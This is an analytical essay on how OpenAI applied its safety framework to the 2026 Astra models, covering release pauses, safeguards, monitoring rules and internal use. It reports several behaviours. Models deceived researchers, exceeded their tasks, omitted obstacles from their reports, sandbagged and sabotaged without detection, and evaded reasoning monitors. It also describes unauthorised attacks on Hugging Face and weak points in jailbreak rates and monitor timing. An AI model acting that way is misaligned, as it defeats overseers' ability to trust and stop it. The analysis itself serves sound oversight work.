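OpenAI first had to apply the highest level in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out this level in cybersecurity for an unreleased model called Astra. A model reaches the level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

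| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face hack, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
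| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

For most models, the framework's main restriction applies to deployment. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it also promised to halt further development until it had specified them.

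In practice, OpenAI halted only part of the work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Work that already met the new controls continued. This fits the promise if the controls announced on 7 August counted as the missing standard. But in that case, OpenAI would have written the standard, decided which work met it, and cleared the model for release in less than four weeks.

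OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the measures still brought "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the use it monitors. Staff and investors did not revolt, which suggests that management can impose a limited pause far more easily than an outside board can dismiss a chief executive.

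### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that such a model could cause severe harm if criminals misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company offered evidence on both risks.

Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyberattack requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters separate from the model, closer monitoring of risky accounts and restrictions on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities.

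To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Monitors check the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically.

One finding in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) weakens this case. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that the model broke security rules less often overall. The results still matter because the monitors were supposed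 to catch whatever training had failed to prevent.

Most of this evidence compares Astra with an earlier model. It shows clear improvement, but without a stated limit on acceptable risk, it cannot show that the remaining risk is low enough. A model that is five times harder to misuse could still be too dangerous if attacks using it could do a hundred times more damage.

### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

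On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

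According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and that ability would have made both faults more dangerous.

These accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, not to a named person or the Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made the decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Management most likely stopped its own product, although the committee could have applied pressure in private.

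OpenAI has also published only part of the standard. The Critical threshold has a written definition, but it covers what a model can do, and OpenAI had already released a model above it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a separate standard for behaviour. OpenAI's statements in August and early September refer to a "very high standard for alignment" and to higher thresholds in training, but give no pass mark. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have stopped a more profitable model with the same results.

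The decision is nevertheless good evidence that the tests can stop a release. But OpenAI had relatively little to lose, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and a replacement was ready by November. Stopping a release would be harder if OpenAI had nothing else to sell and a competitor had just overtaken it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra goes on sale

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sets out the company's safety assessment, which rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two kinds of dangerous ability. Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

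Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It said this supported the Critical rating. The models had no human help, but their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore supports OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous the models could be, but provides little evidence about whether the safeguards are strong enough, which is what the release depended on.

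OpenAI justified the release by saying it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarises the system card, describes mixed test results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into breaking its rules, and partly corrected this before release.

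Comparing these results with what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra suggests but does not prove that OpenAI will release a new model if it behaves roughly as well as the last one. Mowshowitz objects that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the models harder to control. Wider use also increases the risk. If two successive models each seriously exceed their instructions once in 100,000 tasks, but customers give the newer one five times as many tasks, it will cause five times as many incidents. A more capable model could also do more damage in each incident.

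Outside testers did improve the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested without external filters, that rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch, which would have left little time to deal with a serious new problem.

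### Models that never leave the company

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the companies. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

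Keeping a model inside the company mainly reduces the risk of misuse, because criminals cannot open an account, the company knows who its users are, and it can withdraw access in minutes. But OpenAI acknowledges that the danger of unauthorised actions by the model itself applies to internal development as much as to public release.

A rule that applies only at release takes effect too late. Before release, a model runs in training and tests, and employees may use it to write code and conduct research, often with access to valuable internal systems. The rule never applies to a model that the company does not release, including one that fails its release tests. A decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, does not by itself determine whether staff may use it.

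The Hugging Face hack showed that internal work can harm outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

AI self-improvement is an even clearer case, because a model that speeds up AI research creates this risk mainly inside the company, where the research takes place. Withholding the model from the public leaves most of that risk in place and makes outsiders less likely to notice it. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model above the High threshold that it was deploying "externally", which leaves open whether an internal model had already crossed that threshold.

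Internal use is not entirely without rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover it in their published frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and the company has added several measures since the hack:

- It must test a model's alignment before staff can use it, and a bad result blocks that use (OpenAI).
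- Monitors watch all use of Astra with tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work (OpenAI).
- Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are assessing models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

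The 30-minute rule is a good example of a limit that someone has to act on, because uncertainty leads to a pause rather than more discussion. It may still be slow for software. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so with the 30 minutes under the rule, up to an hour could pass before anyone stops it. An agent that acted every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that hour.

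OpenAI also wants to require written safety documentation before any frontier training run based on trial and error continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still writing the framework. Until OpenAI finishes it, the rules for continuing a training run will be less settled than those for releasing a model.

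The Safety and Security Committee's powers have a similar gap. The attorneys general let it require safeguards during development and at release, but they mention halting only for releases. The committee could probably stop internal use by demanding a safeguard the company did not yet have. But it would first need to know about the model, and an internal model has no launch date to prompt a review.

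When Axios asked about the employees' concerns, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That response addresses the fear of a reckless launch but not internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility begins in training, that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that it "may slow down or hold back" even to its own detriment. Like much of Anthropic's current policy, this leaves the decision to slow down or hold back to its leaders.

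Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with management and forced the board to give way by threatening to leave. Employees who wanted to stop a model could make the same threat against management, but only if enough of them knew about the model and agreed that it was dangerous.
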